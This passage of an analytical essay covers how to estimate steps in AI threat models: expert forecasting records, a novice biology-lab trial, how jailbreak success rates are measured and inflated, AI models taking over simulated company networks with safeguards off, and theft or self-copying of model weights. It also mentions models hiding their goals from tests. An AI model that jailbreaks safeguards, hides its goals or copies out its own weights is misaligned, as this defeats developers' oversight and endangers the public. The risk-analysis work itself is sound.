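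E shows why dividing a step further can be pointless. Righetti splits it into three conditions with probabilities of 40%, 50% and 80%, which multiply to 16%, and rounds this to about 20%. The three probabilities are no easier to check than the overall estimate, because they draw heavily on private conversations. The survey was little help here because its answers clustered at two extremes and some participants seem to have misunderstood the question.

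The historical record doesn't show which of these rates is right either. No lone attacker has caused an epidemic, but that is to be expected at any of them. Even at a risk of 1% a year, there would be a 74% chance of no such epidemic in 30 years.

### The review by experts and forecasters

Six experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the model. Each gave a range for every parameter, saw the total those answers implied, and made a final estimate, which could differ from that total. They could also revise their answers after seeing a summary of one another's reasons. Their median estimate was 0.1% a year without AI (90% range 0.01–1%) and 0.6% with it (0.1–3.3%).

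These figures are close to Righetti's but do not independently confirm them, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before answering. The medians also hide large disagreements, and on some parameters two reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. The typical range widened along the chain, from a factor of about 10 for the number of people who could succeed to 100 for the yearly risk of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

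### Two calculations about nuclear terrorism

The reviewers at least filled in the same model. Analysts who build their own models can reach very different totals, even when they all divide an attack into a series of steps.

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, gives an example with values that the article calls plausible. Two terrorist groups each have a 30% chance of trying to acquire a bomb or nuclear material in a given year, so the expected number of attempts is 0.6 a year. A group can try theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, the black market or a friendly state. These are alternatives, so Bunn multiplies the chance that a group chooses each route by the chance that it works, and adds the results. A group chooses theft by outsiders with a probability of 20%, and such a theft works with a probability of 20%, which gives 0.04. The two figures are 30%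 and 30% for theft by insiders, 30% and 20% for the black market, and 20% and 5% for a friendly state, so the total is

0.04 + 0.09 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.20.

The group must then end up with a working bomb (40%) and deliver and detonate it (70%), so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056, or 5.6%. With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4%, and the risk over ten years is 29%.

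John Mueller, a political scientist whose 2009 book argues that people worry too much about nuclear weapons, set out an opposing calculation in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* (Issues in Science and Technology). The article lists 20 barriers that nuclear terrorists would have to overcome on what Mueller considers their most promising route. If they had a 50% chance of overcoming each one, which Mueller regards as heavily biased in their favour, an attempt would have less than a one in a million chance of success. If they had a one in three chance at each barrier, the chance of success would be one in 3.5 billion.

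Even Mueller's more generous figure is almost 60,000 times lower than Bunn's. Much of the gap comes from the number of steps. Terrorists would need an 87% chance at each of the 20 barriers to match Bunn's 5.6%, although even 50% sounds generous for any single barrier. Bunn's calculation has only three stages (getting the material, building the bomb and using it), and each would need a probability of about 1% to match Mueller's one in a million.

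Dividing a scenario into more steps shouldn't change the total probability if each step's probability is conditional on success in the earlier steps. A group that has already overcome 15 barriers probably has unusual skill and resources, so it should have a better chance than an average group of overcoming the next one. Mueller uses the same probability for every barrier, which probably makes the total too low. Bunn's total may well be too high, since little evidence supports the values used. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, point out that the estimates for the black market are based on two groups, neither of which succeeded in buying nuclear material.

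Downes and Hobbs report that published estimates differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, from one in three billion to more than one in two per year. Some of this difference comes from mixing units. Mueller's one in three billion is the chance per attempt, and Bunn cites the book behind the highest estimate as a source for probabilities over a decade. But correcting the units still leaves an enormous gap, and Downes and Hobbs conclude that any number for the total probability is misleading. They would use the models to find where analysts disagree, so that researchers know what to study.

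Readers can tell where analysts disagree only if the analysts estimate the same steps. If Mueller had given probabilities for Bunn's three stages, readers could see whether the dispute is mainly about getting the material, building the bomb or using it.

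## Finding out whether experts are reliable at a step

Even well-chosen steps are of little use if nobody can estimate them reliably. Before using an expert's numbers, the analyst should find out whether people in the same field have been right about similar questions. If nobody has checked, the analyst can at least ask whether the expert could learn the answers to such questions through their work.

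### Two conditions for skilled judgement

Daniel Kahneman had mostly studied experts' mistakes, while Gary Klein had studied their successes, such as fire commanders' ability to tell that a building is about to collapse. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they compared the evidence from their two branches of psychology, which had come to opposite views of experts, and agreed that a professional's intuitions deserve trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that certain cues reliably go with certain outcomes, and the professional must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

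Some nurses in neonatal intensive care can detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests do. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the signs they were using, including some that weren't yet in the medical literature. Stock traders also get plenty of practice and fast feedback, but their work doesn't meet the first condition, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. In a study by Tetlock that ran for many years, experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead.

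A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players never know the next card, but good players reliably win more over many hands. Similarly, a step that succeeds once in 50 attempts can be easy to judge if the rate is stable and someone has watched many attempts.

Quick feedback can still be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century doctor who kept correctly predicting which patients on a ward would get typhoid. The doctor felt each patient's tongue without washing between patients, and so gave them the disease. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of a shop manager who sells out of a product, never learns how many more customers wanted it, and so tends to underestimate demand. Network defenders similarly can count only the intrusions they notice.

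Kahneman and Klein were writing about quick intuitions. An expert who estimates a probability for a threat model can take hours and look things up, but still needs feedback. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who say they are 90% sure are typically right only about 70% of the time. When weather forecasters give a 90% chance of rain, it rains 90% of the time. They make a forecast every day, learn within a day whether it was right, and use the same definition of rain each time.

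An expert's confidence is no substitute for such a record. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt able to predict who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate.

### Knowing a field and forecasting in it

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about how well experts judge because they studied different tasks. Some mostly studied judgements about human behaviour, as in clinical psychology, while others studied fields such as physics, where the objects of study don't change. In the evidence Shanteau reviewed, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance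 analysts judged well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts judged badly. This is a problem for threat models, because intelligence analysts are the obvious people to ask whether a group intends to attack.

Shanteau also listed features of a task that favour good judgement, including repetition, feedback and problems that people can break into parts. The last of these supports decomposition. But dividing a question doesn't create repetition or feedback, and the parts of an unpredictable question may be unpredictable too.

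Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, because they did some parts of their jobs well and others badly. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are like this. Auditors who are good with hard figures, such as the money customers owe, may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A job title is therefore weak evidence that someone can judge a particular step.

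Experts can also know a subject thoroughly without being able to forecast what will happen in it. Larrick and Feiler give the example of financial analysts, who can work out what a company is worth but can't reliably predict whether its share price will rise. Similarly, a virologist may know exactly why an experiment failed but not be able to estimate reliably how many beginners would complete it in eight weeks without a teacher. Virologists probably get little feedback on such estimates, since the beginners they meet usually have supervisors.

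Where the regularities are weak, a simple formula often predicts at least as well as an expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgements with mechanical predictions. The mechanical predictions were better in 63 studies and worse in eight, and the other 65 found no difference. An analyst can use such a formula as a minimum standard and prefer the expert only if the expert has beaten it.

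### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The best direct test of experts on a step from a threat model concerns laboratory work by novices, one of the parameters in Righetti's model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that Active Site ran with 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Righetti was one of the paper's senior authors. In the trial, 76 people could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use leading AI models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks, with goals but no instructions.

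The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Five did so with the internet only (6.6%) and four with AI (5.2%), a difference that chance could easily explain. AI may still have helped people get further. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages and had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

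Before these results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted them for the Forecasting Research Institute. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median respondent expected 12% of novices to succeed with only the internet and 27% with AI. Virologists gave the highest medians, 30% and 40%. Superforecasters' medians, 8% and 16%, were closest to the results, and biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups.

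Because so few people succeeded, some of these errors could be due to chance. The 95% ranges for the true success rates are about 3–14% with the internet only and 2–13% with AI. Without AI, the overall forecast of 12% and the superforecasters' 8% both fall within the range. Both of the virologists' forecasts were clearly too high, and every group overestimated success with AI.

It is harder to tell who was right about the size of AI's effect. The whole group's medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, while the trial makes a gain of more than about seven points unlikely. In relative terms, the whole group's medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.3, the superforecasters' by 2 and the virologists' by 1.3. The trial's ratio was 0.79, but its 95% range, 0.24 to 2.62, includes all three. Someone who needs an absolute success rate for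 a threat model should be wary of the virologists' figures, but the trial doesn't show that they were worse at judging relative uplift.

The evidence that superforecasters were better than the experts is also limited. None of the differences Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. The closest was between virologists and everyone else in their forecasts for the AI group (p = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the respondents at random, the three groups came out in the same order more than 75% of the time, which leaves considerable doubt.

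A broader measure of accuracy also favoured the superforecasters. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions, and the 15 most accurate people were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of having no virologists in the top 15 would be only about 1.5%. But the cut-off of 15 was arbitrary, and all 12 questions concerned a single study. The results are a good reason to include superforecasters on a panel, but they are too weak to justify leaving out the virologists.

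### What the forecasters did with the result

The same respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

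A small revision was reasonable because the outbreak question also covered laboratory accidents and skilled attackers, and it concerned 2028, when AI models would be more capable than those in the trial. Respondents did regard novices' success as relevant. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

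The 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards. These figures are lower than the whole group's, but the trial can't show whether they are more accurate, because it tested how well people forecast novices' laboratory work, not how well they judge terrorists' intentions or the spread of an epidemic.

Respondents' estimates also moved closer together, but by then they had seen the same results and one another's forecasts, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Their median forecast for the AI group in a 2026 repeat of the trial was 7%, and half of them answered between 6% and 7.5%. That range is narrow for a trial in which one extra success would change the result by 1.3 percentage points.

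### A test score that came years early

Experts made the opposite mistake about a written test of virology skills. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well people or AI models can troubleshoot experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

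Most participants expected AI to reach that score after 2030, but the institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. The Active Site trial began two months later, with models that the researchers had chosen for their scores on biology tests. Novices who used the models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than those who didn't. Answering troubleshooting questions on a test is evidently very different from helping a beginner through weeks of practical work.

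The estimates of epidemic risk are puzzling too. If 1.5% was the right figure once AI reached the score, one would expect estimates to rise after April 2025, but the 77 people who forecast the Active Site trial later that year again gave a median of 0.3%. This fivefold difference is large even considering that the two groups of respondents were different, the second question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, and some people may not have known about o3's score.

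One possible explanation is that respondents inferred more from the condition than the analyst intended. The condition was that AI would reach the score by early 2026. For someone who expected this after 2030, it would mean that AI was progressing much faster than they had thought, and they may have raised their estimate partly for that reason. An analyst who wants to isolate the effect of one ability should therefore ask experts what else they assumed had changed.

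Respondents also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%, or at 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Neither the test score nor the trial shows whether these estimates are right.

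### Experts' record on AI progress

The two biology studies suggest that experts underrate AI's progress on benchmarks, or standard tests, and overrate its practical effects. Other forecasts broadly support the first claim but not the second.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers the 38 questions that now have answers. AI did better than most participants had expected on three benchmarks and reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, experts had given these four outcomes a 24.6% chance, and superforecasters 9.7%. But both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't sceptical of all new technology. They expected hydrogen to be cheaper in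 2024 than it was, and much more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. They easily beat educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but not enough to beat the trend rule. Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risks, so a good short-term record is little help in deciding whose estimate of an AI catastrophe to believe.

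More recent forecasts have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are among the most famous open problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, found by its AI agents. Few people who gave a 60% chance by 2040 can have expected a solution so soon, though the solution doesn't in itself make their forecast wrong.

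*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 94% in September. The panel also forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Experts surveyed in April and May 2026 expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

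Some forecasters have done much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the predictions of 421 people, many of whom worked in AI and expected it to advance rapidly. Their median forecasts were close to the result on several benchmarks. Others have overestimated the pace of progress. The scenario *AI 2027* described very fast progress towards superintelligence, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as it predicted. They later raised this estimate to 75%.

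| Quantity | Forecasters | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified score (programming), end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld score (using a computer), end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench score (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
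| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
| Novices completing the core laboratory tasks with AI, mid-2025 | Parry's 77 | 27% | 5.2% | Too high |

The last three rows concern effects outside benchmarks. Forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed and how concerned the public would be, but underestimated revenue. Todd adds that most panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the true figure was 5.7%. They were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output by now. The claim that experts overrate practical effects therefore rests mainly on the laboratory trial.

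Epoch AI draws a different lesson about biology, concluding that its forecasters underestimated how much AI could help non-experts. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risks from its models from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and OpenAI did so. But a company's rating is a judgement about what a model can do, whereas the trial counted what people achieved with one. Both results can be true, especially since OpenAI's later models were more capable than those in the trial.

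An analyst therefore shouldn't correct every expert estimate in the same direction. For a benchmark score, it makes sense to extend the recent trend and ask experts why they would depart from it. For a practical effect, the analyst needs a trial or records of real use. Such evidence goes out of date quickly as models improve. The 5.2% success rate came from mid-2025 models, so it is a poor guide to what novices could do with late-2026 models.

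### Scoring typical steps

For each step, the analyst can ask how regular the environment is, how good the feedback is, and how well people have forecast similar events. The answers vary greatly within a single threat model. Jailbreaks, which get an AI model to ignore its safeguards, are at one extreme because testers can try thousands of them on the same model and see at once which work. They can therefore measure the success rate and have little need for expert forecasts. Network intrusion is also easy to test repeatedly on a practice network, but defenders of a real network may change their behaviour once an attack begins.

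Government responses are harder to judge. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that successful AI forecasters owe their reputation mainly to predictions about technology. For example, the technical predictions in the 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* held up, while most of its political ones didn't. Crowds do better on many ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, across about a million questions and contracts, the probabilities in collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though there was systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. A good record of predicting whether a law will pass this year is only weak evidence that a forecaster can predict how a government would respond to an unprecedented AI disaster.

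Experts' judgments about the goals of future AI systems are even harder to check. Researchers can test today's models many times, but a model that hid its goals could behave just as well in tests as one with nothing to hide. In that case, good results would make developers more confident in their judgments about a model's goals but no more accurate.

The analyst should still include a step that scores low in the table, because leaving it out would treat it as certain to succeed. For such a step, the analyst should use a wide range of probabilities and consult several kinds of forecaster. These can now include AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found the best AI systems about as accurate as superforecasters on its test questions. That record, too, applies only to the kinds of question in the test.

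| Step | Regularity | Feedback | Tested record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak success | High for a fixed model, lower when developers change its defences | Good: immediate and clear | Forecasts matter little, because testers can measure the rate |
| Network intrusion | High on practice networks, medium on real ones | Good for testers, incomplete for defenders | Limited: forecasters underrated AI's 2025 Cybench score by 20 points |
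| Novice laboratory work | Medium: the tasks are stable, but people's skills vary | Medium in trials, poor in ordinary laboratory jobs | One trial: all groups overestimated success with AI, virologists most |
| Attackers' intent | Low: attempts are rare, and motives differ | Poor: plans are secret, and many never come to light | Poor for intelligence analysts generally, untested for AI-assisted attacks |
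| Government response | Medium for routine decisions, low for unprecedented crises | Slow and often ambiguous | Mixed on short-term questions, poor on long-range politics |
| AI goals | Unknown: future systems may differ from present ones | Poor, and misleading if a model hides its goals | None for systems that don't exist yet |

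## Measuring a step: jailbreak rates, network intrusion and theft of model weights

Besides jailbreaks and network break-ins, testers can partly measure how well AI models could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But each measured rate depends on the test conditions, so an analyst using it in a threat model has to list how the real situation differs and estimate how much each difference matters.

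### What a jailbreak rate measures

Researchers usually report an attack success rate for jailbreaks. They choose a set of harmful requests, apply a jailbreaking method to each, and have a grader, often another AI model, decide which replies count as successes. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the name is misleading, because the result is usually the share of requests that worked at least once, however many tries that took. They cite Huang and colleagues, who reported an 89% success rate for their own method and 31% for a rival, but gave their own method 392 tries at each request and the rival one. A method that works 1% of the time would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

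The grader can matter even more than the number of tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests. One method had a success rate of 96.0% with a grader that only checked for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a grader trained on human preferences, and 2.7% with one that judged how specific and convincing the answers were. It ranked first of the eight methods with the first two graders and last with the third. The researchers found that 31 of one model's 50 replies merely restated the request.

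When graders disagree, someone has to compare them with human judgements to find out which is right. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) did this for six widely used graders. On a set of 400 replies, the best one agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly counted 5.8% of failures as successes. On a harder set with no outright refusals, another grader was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

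These errors are especially damaging when true success is rare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

reported rate = (share of successes recognised × true rate) + (share of failures miscounted × (1 − true rate)).

Suppose that the true rate is 0.1% and that a grader recognises 90% of successes and miscounts 5.8% of failures. The reported rate is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.058 × 0.999 = 0.059, or 5.9%,

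which is 59 times too high. The error would probably be smaller in practice, since most replies would be plain refusals, which are easy to grade. Even so, an analyst who needs a rate well below 1% should have people check every reply that the grader counts as a success.

Test requests can also be poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another research team had used as examples of violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. Only one was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers poorly chosen requests like these will look unsafe without being any more useful to a terrorist or criminal.

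### From one try to many

If each try has a 0.1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63, or 63%.

The answer can be far lower if success depends on a rare skill. Suppose one person in 100 has the skill and succeeds in 10% of tries, while everyone else always fails. The average is still 0.1% per try. But if one randomly chosen person makes all 1,000 tries, the chance of success is only about 1%, because that person probably lacks the skill. If 1,000 randomly chosen people each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% again. The analyst therefore needs to know who is trying as well as how often.

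Requests differ in the same way. Some never work, and others work occasionally. Nguyen and colleagues put their 50 requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. The strictest of their graders counted no successes when they made each request once, but at least one success for half of the requests when they made each one 100 times. Some of these successes may be grading errors, because the grader had 100 chances per request to mistake a failure for a success. Still, a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse.

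OpenAI's figures show how much the assumption about repeated tries matters. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that gets through has fallen from 41% to 8.5%. If each try at a request had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker with 20 tries would succeed 83% of the time. If instead the same 8.5% of requests always work and the rest never do, repeating a request doesn't help, and the figure stays at 8.5%. An analyst can't tell which of these is closer to the truth unless OpenAI also reports how often each request worked over many tries.

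### Forecasting rare failures

Once millions of people use a model, replies that never appeared in testing may appear regularly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict this from a small test. They estimate the probability that each request will produce a harmful reply, even when that probability is tiny. They then use the ten highest probabilities to work out how quickly the maximum rises as the number of requests grows.

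Their method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability of a harmful reply by the same factor. In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests has a one in a million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing a harmful reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink to 2.67 for 10,000 requests and 1.78 for 100,000, which gives probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A developer could therefore predict a noticeable failure rate before seeing any harmful replies.

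Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is good enough for a step whose value would otherwise be a guess, but the test conditions were favourable: the small and large sets of requests came from the same source, and most tests measured the probability of one particular harmful answer. The method also doesn't account for real attackers, who learn from refusals and change their requests.

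### Using a jailbreak rate in a threat model

Even a perfectly measured jailbreak rate gives only the chance that a model answers. The analyst must still estimate whether the answer is correct, whether it adds anything to what the attacker could find elsewhere, and whether the attacker can act on it. In the Active Site trial, even models without safety filters did not raise novices' success rate on the core tasks.

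The jailbreak may also be unnecessary. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The institute found that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. The downloadable models' safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access to the models. A threat model that treats a jailbreak as a required step therefore makes the same mistake as the one that required inside help for invoice fraud. An open model belongs on a separate branch, where the risk depends on how capable that model is and not on a closed model's jailbreak rate.

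### Simulated networks

To test whether AI models can break into networks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks made for attack exercises. It used to rely on short public hacking puzzles. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and did not represent defenders' monitoring well. According to Ghanem, the needs of risk modelling shaped the ranges that replaced them.

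In April 2026, an AI model completed one of these ranges for the first time. The range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute estimates that its 32 steps would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

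The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra. The median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and cost $429 and took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said they had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

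Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74% on this network. The uncertainty about how often AI could take over company networks in general is much larger, because all 12 runs attacked the same network, making the sample size one. If that network had an unusual weakness, every run could have benefited from it.

### How the test differs from a real break-in

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that a configuration mistake in the Zero Energy network let the models reach protected parts of it without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. Other conditions also made the test easier than a real attack, although a few made it harder.

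| Condition of the test | What it means for a threat model |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' safeguards | Success rate is too high for ordinary users, but relevant to someone who jailbreaks or steals the model |
| Automatic protection ran, but no person or AI responded to alerts | Too high for organisations with attentive security staff |
| A mistake gave the models extra starting access | Too high for an attacker who starts outside, closer for one who already has some access |
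| One built-in protection was off, and software updates dated from before September 2026 | Too high for fully updated networks |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear: real networks differ in both directions |
| The models had no human help, and a larger budget might have improved results | Too low for a skilled attacker who uses AI as an assistant |

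The analyst can turn each important difference into its own question instead of reducing the success rate by an arbitrary amount to allow for them all. Suppose an AI model would take over a certain kind of network in 95% of attempts if nobody responded. If security staff shut out the intruder in 60% of those cases, the success rate is 0.95 × 0.4, or 38%. If they do so in only 10%, it is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%. The analyst would learn much more from a better estimate of how often staff shut out the intruder than from testing whether 95% should be 98%.

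Tests of real organisations provide evidence on that question. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes two simulated attacks by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Its testers got into both organisations. Staff at a water facility quickly isolated the intrusion, but a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they show how widely it could vary. They also suggest asking experts in security monitoring a more specific question, which is how often a given type of organisation would notice and stop an intruder that needs about 15 hours.

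The security company Irregular tests models on other targets, using tasks that involve real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none of the most difficult, labeled "elite". The same model succeeded in every run it completed against Zero Energy. The two tests measure different skills, since Irregular's challenges involve finding unknown flaws in particular products, while a network offers an intruder many possible routes. An analyst who used either result as a general "chance that AI hacks the target" could be badly wrong. GPT-6 Astra also did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human labels of difficulty may not be a reliable guide to what AI finds hard.

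Even the defensive benefits of AI are hard to predict from tests. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK's science ministry (DSIT) and cybersecurity centre (NCSC), warns that a model with a high benchmark score may not find and fix real flaws. DSIT and NCSC therefore ran weekly sessions in which staff used AI to scan the government's public code. Such trials are slower than benchmarks but leave fewer differences between the test and real use for the analyst to estimate.

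### How quickly a measurement expires

An analyst who measured AI's success rate on The Last Ones in March 2026 would have recorded zero. By April, the best estimate was 30%, with a 95% range of about 7–65%. By December, models succeeded in every completed run against a much better defended network. A threat model that still used April's figure would understate what AI can do, even though the figure was right at the time.

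Extending the trend helps, but the trend has changed. The institute also tracks the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 the institute revised the figure to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection too. Over a year, the length would grow by a factor of 2.8 under the first estimate and 5.9 under the second.

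Success rates are also poor at showing gradual progress. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. When every run fails, testers can't tell whether a model is close to succeeding, and when every run succeeds, they can't tell how much harder a network it could handle. A developer can get earlier warning by counting completed steps, as the institute did with The Last Ones, or by using several networks of increasing difficulty. The analyst should record the model's name and the test date next to each measured value in the threat model, and repeat the test when a stronger model appears.

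### Theft of model weights by outsiders

Copying a model's weights out of its developer's systems is called exfiltration. Someone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's monitoring and remove its safeguards. Zero Energy's results with safeguards off therefore better indicate what a thief could do with GPT-6.2 Astra than what a customer could do.

Theft of the weights by outsiders and copying of the weights by the model itself need separate branches in a threat model, because they depend on very different motives and starting positions. Some obstacles, such as limits on sending data out of the network, apply to both.

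The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for protecting model weights from theft. Each level describes the strongest attackers that a developer's defences would probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 covers professionals who attack opportunistically, and level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers most ordinary operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, such as leading intelligence agencies, and level 5 covers most of their top-priority operations.

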